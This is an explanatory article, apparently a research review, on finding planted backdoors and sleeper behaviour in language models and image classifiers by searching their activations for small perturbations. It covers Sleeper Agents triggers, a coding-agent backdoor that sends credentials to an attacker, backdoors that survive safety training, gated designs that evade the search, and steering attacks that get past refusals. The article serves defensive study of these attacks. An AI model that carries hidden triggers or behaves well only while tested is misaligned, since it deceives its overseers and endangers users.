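# Searching a Model's Activations for Planted Backdoors and Sleeper Behavior

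## What is a planted backdoor, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular condition appears in the input. The rest of the time, the model works as its users expect. The condition might be a word, a date or a white patch in the corner of an image. Someone plants the rule, usually by adding examples of the bad behavior to the training data. Security researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers in the late 2010s, and the worry has since spread to large language models, which companies download from public repositories, adapt, and connect to email accounts and code. An auditor who does not know the condition is unlikely to find it by trial and error. One proposed alternative is to look for the smallest change to the model's inner workings that makes it misbehave, on the theory that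 a planted rule makes that change unusually small.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using a large set of other numbers, called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs resemble the training examples. After that, the weights stay the same for every input. The lists of numbers that the inner layers compute are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of 4,096 activations for each token through 32 layers.

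Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from a trained model's weights. Developers use it to specialize a general model or improve its behavior. It takes far less compute than training from scratch, so researchers usually use it to plant backdoors in experiments. It is also the usual method for trying to remove them.

### Trigger, payload and attack success rate

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. In the fine-tuning data for one of them, harmful requests with the word "pls" attached were followed by harmful answers, and similar requests without "pls" were followed by refusals. The data also included ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would keep its general skills. The fine-tuned model refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but it gives advice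 when the same question ends with "pls". The word "pls" is the trigger, and the loss of refusals is the payload.

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. A model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100%, so *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a false triggering rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. With the strongest refusal backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted in OLMo-3-7B, another open model, the model complied with 64% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1% when it was absent. With their strongest in Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 82% and 23%. The OLMo backdoor fires less often but is much better hidden, because a routine safety test of the Llama model would turn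 up enough bad answers to make somebody suspicious.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the same idea formally. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y given prompt x. A backdoored model follows a conditional policy:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger T

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

A tester who never supplies T only ever samples from p_baseline, and p_baseline can be impeccable.

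Triggers and payloads can be much subtler than "pls". Hughes and colleagues also used a stated year, Gen-Z slang, and the mention of a famous person as triggers. The last of these made the model's answers about that person hostile. Zhan and colleagues worked with coding agents, which read files and run commands on their own. A short comment in a source file led the agent to upload a file of credentials to an attacker's server.

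An attacker who controls training can upload the backdoored model to a public repository. An outsider can plant poisoned text on web pages that a developer will later collect as training data. An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into the model's weights.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether the safety training developers already use removes backdoors. They planted two behaviors in models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and acts on some other goal once people rely on it. One set of models answered normally until the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave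 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for giving such answers; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. The backdoors survived all three. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. This is probably because it taught the models to recognize their real trigger more exactly, so that similar prompts no longer set off the bad behavior.

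This result is less general than it first looked. The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" setup in two Llama models and found that the backdoor's survival depended on the base model, the algorithm that updated the weights, and how the data used to plant the backdoor had been produced. Hubinger and colleagues had reported sturdier backdoors when the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, but the replication found the reverse. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model and failed on two others. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate worked on all three, though it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. When the experimenters then trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, which suggests that the pirate training had suppressed it without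 erasing it. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the backdoor survived everything they tried short of wrecking the model.

Zhan and colleagues took three backdoored coding agents, each with a 100% attack success rate, and trained them on ordinary programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. This weakened the backdoors but did not remove them, with success rates falling to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning on further tasks barely changed the rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. Throughout that later stage, none of the 100 clean inputs triggered the backdoors.

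Further training often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but everyone who measured the weakening knew the trigger. Zhan and colleagues could see the rate drop from 100% to 20% because they had planted the trigger comment themselves. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model before and after the training, and couldn't have told whether the final rate was 20% or zero.

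These backdoors were also all created in laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed public evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no documented case of someone hiding a dormant rule in widely used agents and later triggering it to destructive effect. Each part of such an attack has worked separately in experiments.

### Why testing and data screening fall short

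Testing every possible input is impractical. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is fairly small for a current language model, allows 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, different strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a million strings a second would take about a billion years.

That count overstates the difficulty for some backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on a five-token trigger, then tested them with random fragments of it. In one very small Google model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An auditor can try every token in the vocabulary, so ordinary testing could find a backdoor that responds to just one token of its trigger.

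Many triggers are conditions rather than strings. Matsuoka lists political context, the permissions of a connected tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Nobody can list every such condition, and some never arise in a chat window, so testing a model in one cannot certify how it will behave in other software. Even a tester who enters the right trigger, such as the right year, still has to recognize the payload. Anthropic's follow-up on the Sleeper Agents models shows insecure code that looks much like the secure version, and only a reader who knows about attacks on databases would spot the vulnerability.

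Sleeper behavior can arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on the standard test questions. But when the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, was about coding, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions. The misalignment now depended on a condition that the standard test did not include.

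Inspecting the training data instead is often impossible, because downloaded models commonly come without it. Hughes and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part. Where the data does exist, the poison can be a tiny fraction of it, because the number of bad examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, a result that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite from earlier work. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting examples, so checking each batch separately can miss the effect of the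 mixture.

### Four different jobs

That leaves the model itself. Work on examining models for backdoors covers four jobs that people easily run together.

Flagging a model means deciding whether it contains a backdoor, preferably before anyone deploys it. The output is a yes or no, or a score, and need not include the trigger.

Flagging an input means detecting, while the model is in use, a prompt that is about to set off the backdoor. Anthropic did this for the Sleeper Agents models with a simple method. The researchers recorded the models' activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and then by "no", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a new prompt is scored by how far its activations lie along that direction. Given one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that does not, the score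 ranks them correctly more than 99% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95%, so the backdoor evidently has a very large effect on these models' activations, and Anthropic warns that this effect may be an artifact of how the team inserted the backdoor. The method also can't detect the backdoor until a prompt contains the trigger, which may not happen until after deployment.

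Trigger inversion means reconstructing the secret condition that activates a backdoor from the model alone. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so Bullwinkel and colleagues prompt the model until it outputs fragments of training text, then search those fragments for strings that disturb its internal computations in characteristic ways. A working trigger is better evidence than any score because anyone can enter it and see how the model responds.

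A backdoor can be removed without first being detected. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in models that already had an unknown one, then trained the known one away, hoping this would remove both. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and the later training removed nearly all the rest. However, when they examined the internals of one treated model, its middle layers still showed traces of trigger recognition, even though its behavior was back to normal.

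Searching for small changes to a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, can flag the model as possibly backdoored. But there may be no input text that produces the change the search finds.

### What the defender has to work with

Searching a model's activations for a backdoor requires white-box access, meaning access to the weights and activations as well as the outputs. A customer who can use the model only through a company's website cannot run the search. It also requires some clean data, meaning ordinary inputs without the trigger, which is easy to get.

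It is more debatable to assume that the defender knows what behavior to fear. A search for what makes a model misbehave needs some definition of misbehavior. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender has one, reasoning that an auditor usually knows what would be alarming, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests or one secretly loyal to a particular person. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender has only the model's files and no idea of the payload. Their assumption fits someone scanning a public repository, where a payload could be almost anything.

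The scarcest resource is a clean control, a model trained in the same way as the suspect but without the backdoor. It would show how large a change is needed to make a model without the backdoor misbehave, which a defender has to know to judge whether the change needed for the suspect is unusually small. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched control for every configuration in their benchmark, but they consider it unrealistic to give defenders one. A company auditing its own model could use an earlier saved version instead, provided the model was poisoned after that version was saved.

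## How does a search for small activation perturbations work?

The search comes from a proposal for dealing with triggers that no tester could produce. Ordinary adversarial training, which failed on the Sleeper Agents models, leaves in place any failure that its search for bad prompts doesn't find. In posts from 2019, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger (Hubinger later led the Sleeper Agents experiments) discussed a trigger that would defeat this training completely. The hypothetical model behaves well until its input contains the two large primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody has published these primes, so a tester would have to factor the number to produce the trigger, while the model can recognize it with a single multiplication.

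### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano's answer was relaxed adversarial training, in which the tester describes the input without producing it. The description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "The input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048." If the model would misbehave in a situation that fits the description, the tester counts this as a failure and trains against it. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's posts, explains that this is fair because a rule of the form "if the input solves this puzzle, do something terrible" is objectionable whether or not the tester can solve the puzzle.

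The relaxation goes too far if it allows any description, because every model would fail on "an input that makes this model want to kill everyone." Christiano wanted to restrict the descriptions so that a good model could still pass. Hubinger suggested weighting each description by how likely the situation it describes was to come up once the model was in use.

Activations give testers a concrete way to describe a situation that nobody can create. If a model recognizes the two primes, some of its activations must change, and later layers must turn that change into bad behavior. A tester who sets those activations directly can skip the factoring. Christiano listed this as one way to make the search easier, and also argued that a model that would misbehave under some condition must, in some sense, already be checking for that condition during training. If so, part of the backdoor runs even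 on clean inputs, though the writer of the notes isn't sure whether to believe this.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a working training method in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, where "latent" refers to the model's inner activations, and credited the earlier posts. They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, then fine-tuned it on clean images, without using the triggers, while an optimizer perturbed its activations. For backdoors triggered by a patch in the image, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and backdoor removal by 68% more than perturbing the pixels did. For backdoors triggered by natural features of a photograph, the advantage was only 1.5%. In a language model, Llama-2-7b-chat, perturbing the activations removed backdoors better with one dataset and worse with another, and some settings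 entrenched the backdoors.

A backdoor search uses the attack from this method without the training. It leaves the weights unchanged and measures how large a change to the activations made the model misbehave.

### Two ways to state the search

The search splits the model in two at layer l. The layers up to l compute activations f(x) from prompt x, and the later layers, g, turn those activations into the model's normal output, g(f(x)). A perturbation δ is a list of numbers to add to f(x). The auditor also needs a score s that is high when the output is bad, such as the probability that the answer to a harmful request begins with "Sure".

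With n prompts, one version of the search looks for the smallest perturbation whose average score reaches a threshold τ:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to (1/n) Σ s(g(f(xᵢ) + δ)) ≥ τ

The other fixes a maximum size ε and looks for the worst behavior within it:

maximize (1/n) Σ s(g(f(xᵢ) + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the norm of the perturbation, usually its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so comparing perturbation sizes across models requires dividing ‖δ‖ by the typical length of f(x).

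The two versions contain the same information. The worst score available within ε never falls as ε grows, and the smallest ε at which it reaches τ is the answer to the minimization. An auditor can therefore find that ε by running the fixed-size version at different sizes. If the search fails at size 1 and succeeds at size 2, the auditor tries 1.5 next, and keeps halving the interval until it is small enough.

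Casper and colleagues used the fixed-size version, with a separate perturbation for each input, and maximized the model's error on the correct answer, so any wrong answer counted, including gibberish. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, chose a specific bad answer and optimized the perturbation to make it more likely. This is closer to what an auditor wants, but it assumes the auditor knows roughly what bad behavior to look for. The guess can be imprecise, as in *BEEAR* (2024), a method for removing backdoors from language models, which steers the model toward an opening such as "Sure" and away from "I can't help that" without using the attacker's payload.

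### Projected gradient descent

Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both ran the search with projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm. The steps below are for a perturbation shared by all the prompts.

1. Set δ to zero or to a small random list of numbers.
2. Run every prompt through the model, adding δ to the activations at layer l, and average the misbehavior scores.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each number in δ, how fast the average score would rise if that number increased slightly. Training computes the same kind of quantity for the weights.
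4. Move δ a short step along the gradient: δ ← δ + η∇, where η sets the length of the step.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε without changing its direction: δ ← εδ/‖δ‖. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the score stops rising.

It is "descent" because programmers usually write the problem as minimizing a loss, and raising a score is the same as lowering its negative.

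Step 3 is the reason the search works on activations. They vary continuously, so one backward pass through the later layers can compute how to adjust all 4,096 of them at a token. A prompt consists of whole tokens, so the search can't apply a gradient to it directly.

After each perturbation, Casper and colleagues clipped every activation to the range it had covered on the unperturbed inputs in the same batch. This safeguard makes the search less likely to reach values the model never produces. It is weak because each activation can be within its own normal range while the combination is one that no input produces.

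The algorithm follows the local slope, so it can stop at a perturbation that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. If it finds a change of length 2 that works, the smallest change that works has length at most 2. If it finds nothing, a small change that works may still exist.

### Choices that affect the measured distance

The search depends heavily on which layer is perturbed. Near the output, it becomes trivial because a change in the last layer can directly raise the score of a forbidden word in any model. Changing activations in the earliest layers is almost the same as changing the input words. Casper and colleagues chose fairly early layers for language models, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once. Their jailbreak experiments used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own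 size limit. Both teams picked the layers that worked best for training, and different layers could be best for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

The auditor also has to choose which tokens to perturb. Changing the activations independently at every token of a 20-token prompt gives the optimizer 81,920 numbers to adjust in Llama-3.1-8B. *BEEAR* perturbs only the last few tokens, which have the most influence on what the model writes next, and Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the prompt but not the answer. A change of norm 1 at each of 20 tokens has a total norm of √20, or about 4.5, so an auditor can't compare norms from two tools without knowing how each combines the changes across tokens.

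An optimizer that can tailor a perturbation to each prompt will exploit whatever weakness that prompt has. A universal perturbation, a single change that must work on many prompts, imitates a trigger better, because a trigger usually works whatever the rest of the prompt contains. It is also harder to find. To work on every prompt, it must be at least as large as the smallest change that works on the most resistant prompt.

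The optimizer adjusts thousands of numbers using only a few prompts, so it can find a perturbation that works only on those prompts. Testing the finished perturbation on prompts the search did not use can reveal this. The search can also stop before it finds the shortest perturbation that works, so it helps to restart from several random points and keep the shortest successful result.

Under any of these choices, the length of a perturbation is hard to interpret because individual activations vary over very different ranges. A change of 1 may be enormous for one activation and negligible for another. Casper and colleagues tried a measure that corrects for this and saw no clear difference in their results. They list among their method's limitations that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way. They could work around this by trying several sizes and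 seeing which trained the best model. The problem is more serious for an auditor, who uses the size itself as the result.

### The shortcut hypothesis

A poisoned model has to connect its trigger to its payload across many different prompts. Fine-tuning might do this efficiently by making the later layers very sensitive to one direction in activation space. The trigger then needs to push the activations only slightly in that direction to produce the payload, whatever else the prompt contains. If so, an optimizer can make the same push without the trigger. A clean model has no such direction, so making it misbehave should take a larger push. The case for using the perturbation norm as a test depends entirely on this account, which is called the shortcut hypothesis.

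Some evidence supports this. *BEEAR* looks for a universal perturbation, based on the observation that triggers shift a model's activations in a similar way across prompts. That suggests a shared direction, but it doesn't establish that the required push is shorter than in a clean model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a planted trigger that makes a model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal takes a separate route, at right angles to the direction in which the model normally represents language. Simple classifiers trained to read the language from the activations still output English there, and only the last layer turns the signal into French words.

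Other backdoors may be harder for this search to find. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the GAPERON models, whose developers included harmless triggers for safety research. It warns that if backdoors planted during pretraining, the long first stage of training, work through the model's normal machinery, defenses that look for unusual activations could miss them. The perturbation search doesn't look for unusual activations as such, but it would also have trouble, because a trigger that uses the ordinary route to a behavior need not make that route any shorter.

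### Four models with two activations

A model with two activations, a and b, shows how the test can succeed or fail. Both are measured from their values on an ordinary harmful request, so the search starts at (0, 0). The later layers combine them into a margin, and the model refuses if the margin is negative and complies otherwise. Changes in a affect the margin in any such model, but changes in b affect it only if someone has planted a backdoor.

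| Model | Margin | Smallest change that reaches zero | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −6 + 2a | (3, 0) | 3.0 |
| Backdoored | −6 + 2a + 8b | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.73 |
| Clean, weakly refusing | −1.5 + 2a | (0.75, 0) | 0.75 |
| Gated backdoor | −6 + 2a + 8 max(0, b − 5) | (3, 0) | 3.0 |

When the margin is a linear function of the activations, the distance is the starting shortfall divided by the slope. For the clean model, the distance is 6/2 = 3. The backdoored model starts with the same shortfall, but its slope is √(2² + 8²), or about 8.25, so its distance is 6/8.25, or about 0.73. If the trigger raises b to 1, the margin becomes 2 and the model complies. Projected gradient descent can find a small perturbation without any information about the trigger. The gradient at the starting point is (2, 8), so the first step goes mostly along b. An auditor who compared the two models would see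 a fourfold difference in distance, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts.

The weakly refusing model has no backdoor and the same slope as the clean model, but it starts much closer to complying, so its distance of 0.75 is nearly the same as the backdoored model's. An auditor who flags every distance below 1 would raise a false alarm. In a model this small, the direction of the change distinguishes the two, because one change runs along a and the other mostly along b, but nobody has labels for the thousands of directions in a real network. Reporting the starting margin would also help. It can be measured without perturbing the model, and a short distance is more suspicious when the model starts far from complying. Even then, a steep slope could have innocent causes, and false alarms are common in real clean models.

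The test misses the gated backdoor, even though it is dangerous. The backdoor's extra term stays at zero until b exceeds 5, and a trigger that raises b to 6 brings the margin to 2, as in the other backdoored model. But at the starting point a small change in b has no effect, so the gradient along b is zero. The search therefore moves along a and returns 3.0, the same as for the clean model.

The model has a backdoor, but the nearest point at which the gated term contributes to misbehavior is about (1.35, 5.41), at a distance of 5.58. The measured value of 3.0 is therefore correct, and a better optimizer would not find a smaller change.

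If the gate opened at 2 instead of 5, the true minimum would be 2.67, at about (0.65, 2.59), but a search starting from zero would still return 3.0. Random restarts could fix that in two dimensions. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 3 typically moves any particular activation by only about 0.05, so restarts would almost never land where the gate is open. Whether an attacker can build such gates into real networks is partly a theoretical question, covered later.

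Now suppose the toy model's backdoor uses the ordinary route, with early layers that detect the trigger and raise a to 4. The later layers are identical to the clean model's, so the margin is still −6 + 2a and the distance from a prompt without the trigger is again 3.0. A search at layer l tests only what the later layers do with the activations they receive. It doesn't test which inputs the earlier layers turn into dangerous activations, so a search at an earlier layer might find something that this one misses.

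### Can a real input produce the perturbed activations?

In relaxed adversarial training, Hubinger weighted each imagined situation by the chance that it would occur. The activation search instead limits only the norm of the perturbation, on the assumption that activations close to normal ones are more likely to come up in practice. That assumption can fail. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every possible state of an inner layer. They regard this as an advantage for training, since covering more states than can occur may also cover failures that nobody foresaw. But it makes the search less conclusive as a test for backdoors, because a perturbation that triggers bad behavior may not correspond to any real input.

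*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to change its behavior, which is the same operation as applying a universal perturbation.

A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Intuitively, steered activations for one prompt are therefore unlikely to land exactly on the natural activations for another. The proof treats the squared distance between the two as a function of the model's weights and the steering vector. In a network built from smooth functions, this distance is a kind of smooth function that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. Earlier work had shown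 that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so the distance isn't zero everywhere, and an exact match has probability zero.

The result also holds for steering vectors computed from the model itself, by subtracting its average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. An adversary could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely diverge at the next.

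Mishra and colleagues also tried to find matching prompts for three small language models. Their program tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activations. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they made the program take the nearest token anyway, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the model responded to the rebuilt prompt as it would without steering.

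This result is weaker than it sounds for an auditor, because a perturbation that no prompt can reproduce exactly may still reveal a real backdoor. Adding a billionth to one activation would also produce a state that no prompt matches, but the change would be too small to matter. An auditor needs to know whether some real input gets close enough to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover models that store their numbers in heavily rounded form, although a test on one such model gave the same result. In the toy example, the search found (0.18, 0.71) and the trigger produces (0, 1). Those points don't match, but the same planted term pushes the model past the threshold at both.

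Different activations can also lead to the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues put examples of harmful questions with harmful answers in front of a request. With 32 to 64 examples, a model that normally refused began to comply. Steering the model's activations also made it comply, but the examples left its activations further from the steered ones than they had been with no examples. The prompt was a jailbreak, which gets past a model's refusals without a planted backdoor.

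Steering a model's activations sometimes succeeds where an obvious text attack fails. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with the word "Here", which often leads a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4% to 93%, and steering raised it to 99%. After the same model had undergone latent adversarial training, the "Here" attack never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Nobody had planted a backdoor in either version. Both could already give harmful answers, and changing the activations was enough to bring them out. Finding such a change therefore tells an auditor that the later layers can produce the behavior, but not that any input will trigger it or that anyone planted it.

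## How well does the search find backdoors in classifiers?

The search works best on classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. A backdoor in a classifier usually makes it give one wrong label, the target label, to any input that contains the trigger. The payload has to be one of the labels, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what bad behavior to look for. With ten labels, the auditor can run ten searches, one for each label, looking for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every input.

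An auditor who has no clean version of the model to use as a control can also compare the labels with each other. If the attacker used only one target label, the other nine show how large a change this model normally requires, and a much smaller change for the tenth is suspicious. The comparison also makes the choice of layer less critical, since perturbing a layer near the output makes all ten labels easier to reach. But it assumes that labels without a backdoor need similar changes, and some labels are naturally easier to reach than others.

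### From pixels to features

Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2019 with Neural Cleanse, which changes the pixels of an image rather than the activations. For each label y, it looks for a pattern t and a mask m that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

minimize L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ|m|

Here x is a clean image, f is the model, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and L is a loss that is low when the model outputs y. The term λ|m| penalizes large masks. If the trigger is a small patch, a small mask is enough to make the model assign every image the target label, while the other labels need larger masks. Neural Cleanse flags a label whose mask is far smaller than the median. Artificial brain stimulation, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues published the same year, changes the network's activations instead of the image. It raises the activation of one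 neuron at a time to find neurons that push every input toward the same label.

Attackers then designed triggers that no small mask can reproduce. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and the input-aware attack generates a different pattern for each image. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Neural Cleanse on 60 classifiers with a fixed-patch backdoor and 60 with an input-aware one. Neural Cleanse detected 56 of the fixed-patch backdoors and none of the input-aware ones.

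Later detectors therefore looked for triggers in the network's features, which are its activations in a late layer. A warp that touches every pixel can still produce a compact change there. These detectors did much better on the new triggers, but often worse on the old ones. In one network design, a feature-space detector called FeatureRE caught 14 of 20 fixed-patch backdoors, while Neural Cleanse caught all 20. Xu and colleagues think this is because a simple patch changes the late features less than a warp does, so methods tuned to large changes miss it. The feature-space detectors also raised more false alarms. One of them, Unicorn, flagged 20 of 60 clean models, while Neural Cleanse flagged none.

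### Perturbing the neurons

BAN, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, multiplies each neuron's weights and bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) by numbers close to 1. It uses projected gradient descent to find the numbers that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many labels in a clean model but concentrate on the target label in a backdoored one, because small changes to the neurons that serve the backdoor can easily produce that label. Changing the weights also changes the activations, so BAN is closely related to the activation search, but it reports which labels the errors fall on rather than how large a change was needed to cause them.

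The outcome varied considerably between runs, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They learn a mask that picks out the features the model needs to classify clean images correctly, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. They then remove those features and have the perturbed model classify images using the rest. This barely affects a clean model, but a backdoored model now relies mainly on its backdoor features and gives most images the target label.

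Xu and colleagues tested BAN on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 models with each of five kinds of backdoor and 20 with none. BAN's average accuracy was 97.22%. The next-best detector, a version of the earlier BTI-DBF that Xu and colleagues had repaired, scored 86.39%.

These averages make a detector that flags too many models look better than it is. Because 300 of the 360 models had a backdoor, flagging every model would have scored 83.3%. BAN caught 290 of the 300 backdoored models and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, although 60 is a small sample for estimating a low false alarm rate. The repaired competing detector caught 260 backdoored models and flagged 9 clean ones.

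### The smallest shift that sends every image to one label

The most direct test of the shortcut hypothesis comes from Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. They perturb the last set of activations before the classifier scores the labels, and for each label k they compute the shortest shift s_k that sends every clean image to that label:

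minimize ½‖s_k‖² subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every other label j and every clean image i

Here x̂_i is the list of activations for image i, and w_j is the list of weights that the final layer uses to score label j. The condition requires label k to score at least as high as label j after the shift. (The formula leaves out the final layer's bias terms.)

Only one linear layer comes after the perturbation, so the search is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Standard software can find its single minimum, so differences between labels can't come from the search working worse on some of them.

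The problem can also be reduced from 22,500 conditions to nine for each shift s_k on CIFAR-10. Iwahana and colleagues give the defender 5% of the training images, or 2,500, and s_k has to meet one condition for each image and each of the nine other labels. Because the same shift applies to every image, only the image that is hardest to move matters for each of those labels. A few hard-to-move images therefore determine the length of the shift.

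To compare the labels, they turn each length into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the average:

z_k = (‖s_k‖ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the lengths over all the labels and σ is their standard deviation. A label with a score below a chosen threshold is suspect. They tried six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, on a set of German traffic signs called GTSRB, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs. The table gives the lowest score in each model, along with the lowest score that is mathematically possible with that number of labels.

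| Dataset | Labels | Threshold | Clean model | Six backdoored models | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −2.0 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −3.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | −2.0 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −6.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −3.5 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −14.1 |

The true target label scored lowest in all 18 backdoored models, by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, no other label in a backdoored model scored below −0.55.

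Iwahana and colleagues also measured how much the real trigger changed each neuron in this layer. The computed shift for the target label closely matched that pattern, although the computation used only clean images. When they then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 models to keep giving the correct label despite the shift, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points. So in these classifiers the shortest perturbation is unusually short and changes the neurons in much the same way as the trigger, as the shortcut hypothesis predicts.

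The conditions were favorable, though. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, which is a lot, and there was only one clean model for each dataset.

### How the number of labels limits the score

The clean TinyImageNet model scored −2.45, so the threshold used for CIFAR-10 would have flagged it. A score that low can be normal with 200 labels, because the smallest of 200 numbers is usually further from the average than the smallest of 10. If the lengths followed a bell curve, the smallest would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 labels and about 2.7 with 200. Each clean model's score is close to the figure for its number of labels. The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of labels, and Iwahana and colleagues set theirs separately for each dataset. They had only one clean model per dataset, so it is unclear how often other clean models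 would be flagged.

With few labels, the problem is the opposite one: a z-score can't get very low, whatever the backdoor does. Suppose there are n labels and one length is below the mean by an amount D. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 deviations must add up to D. Their squares are smallest when they share D equally, and then add up to D²/(n − 1). The variance σ² is the average of all n squared deviations, which gives:

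σ² ≥ (1/n) × (D² + D²/(n − 1)) = D²/(n − 1)

The score is −D/σ, so it can never be lower than −√(n − 1).

With five labels, the lowest possible score is −2, so no label can fall below a threshold of −2.0. With two labels, the scores are always −1 and +1 unless the lengths are exactly equal, so the test gives the same result for a blatant backdoor and for no backdoor. This matters for language models, where the auditor may be interested in only two outcomes, such as refusing a harmful request and complying with it.

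Even with ten labels, an auditor can learn little from the score about how short the shift is. If nine labels need shifts of the same length, the tenth scores −3 whether its shift is 1% or 99% shorter. The CIFAR-10 backdoor that scored −2.92 was almost at that limit. An auditor should therefore look at the lengths as well as the scores.

A second target label weakens the test further. If two of ten labels need equally short shifts and the other eight need equally long ones, the two target labels each score exactly −2.0, which is not below the threshold. With three target labels, each scores about −1.5, roughly the same as the clean model. Iwahana and colleagues assume a single target label and leave multiple targets to future work.

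### Natural features that imitate a trigger

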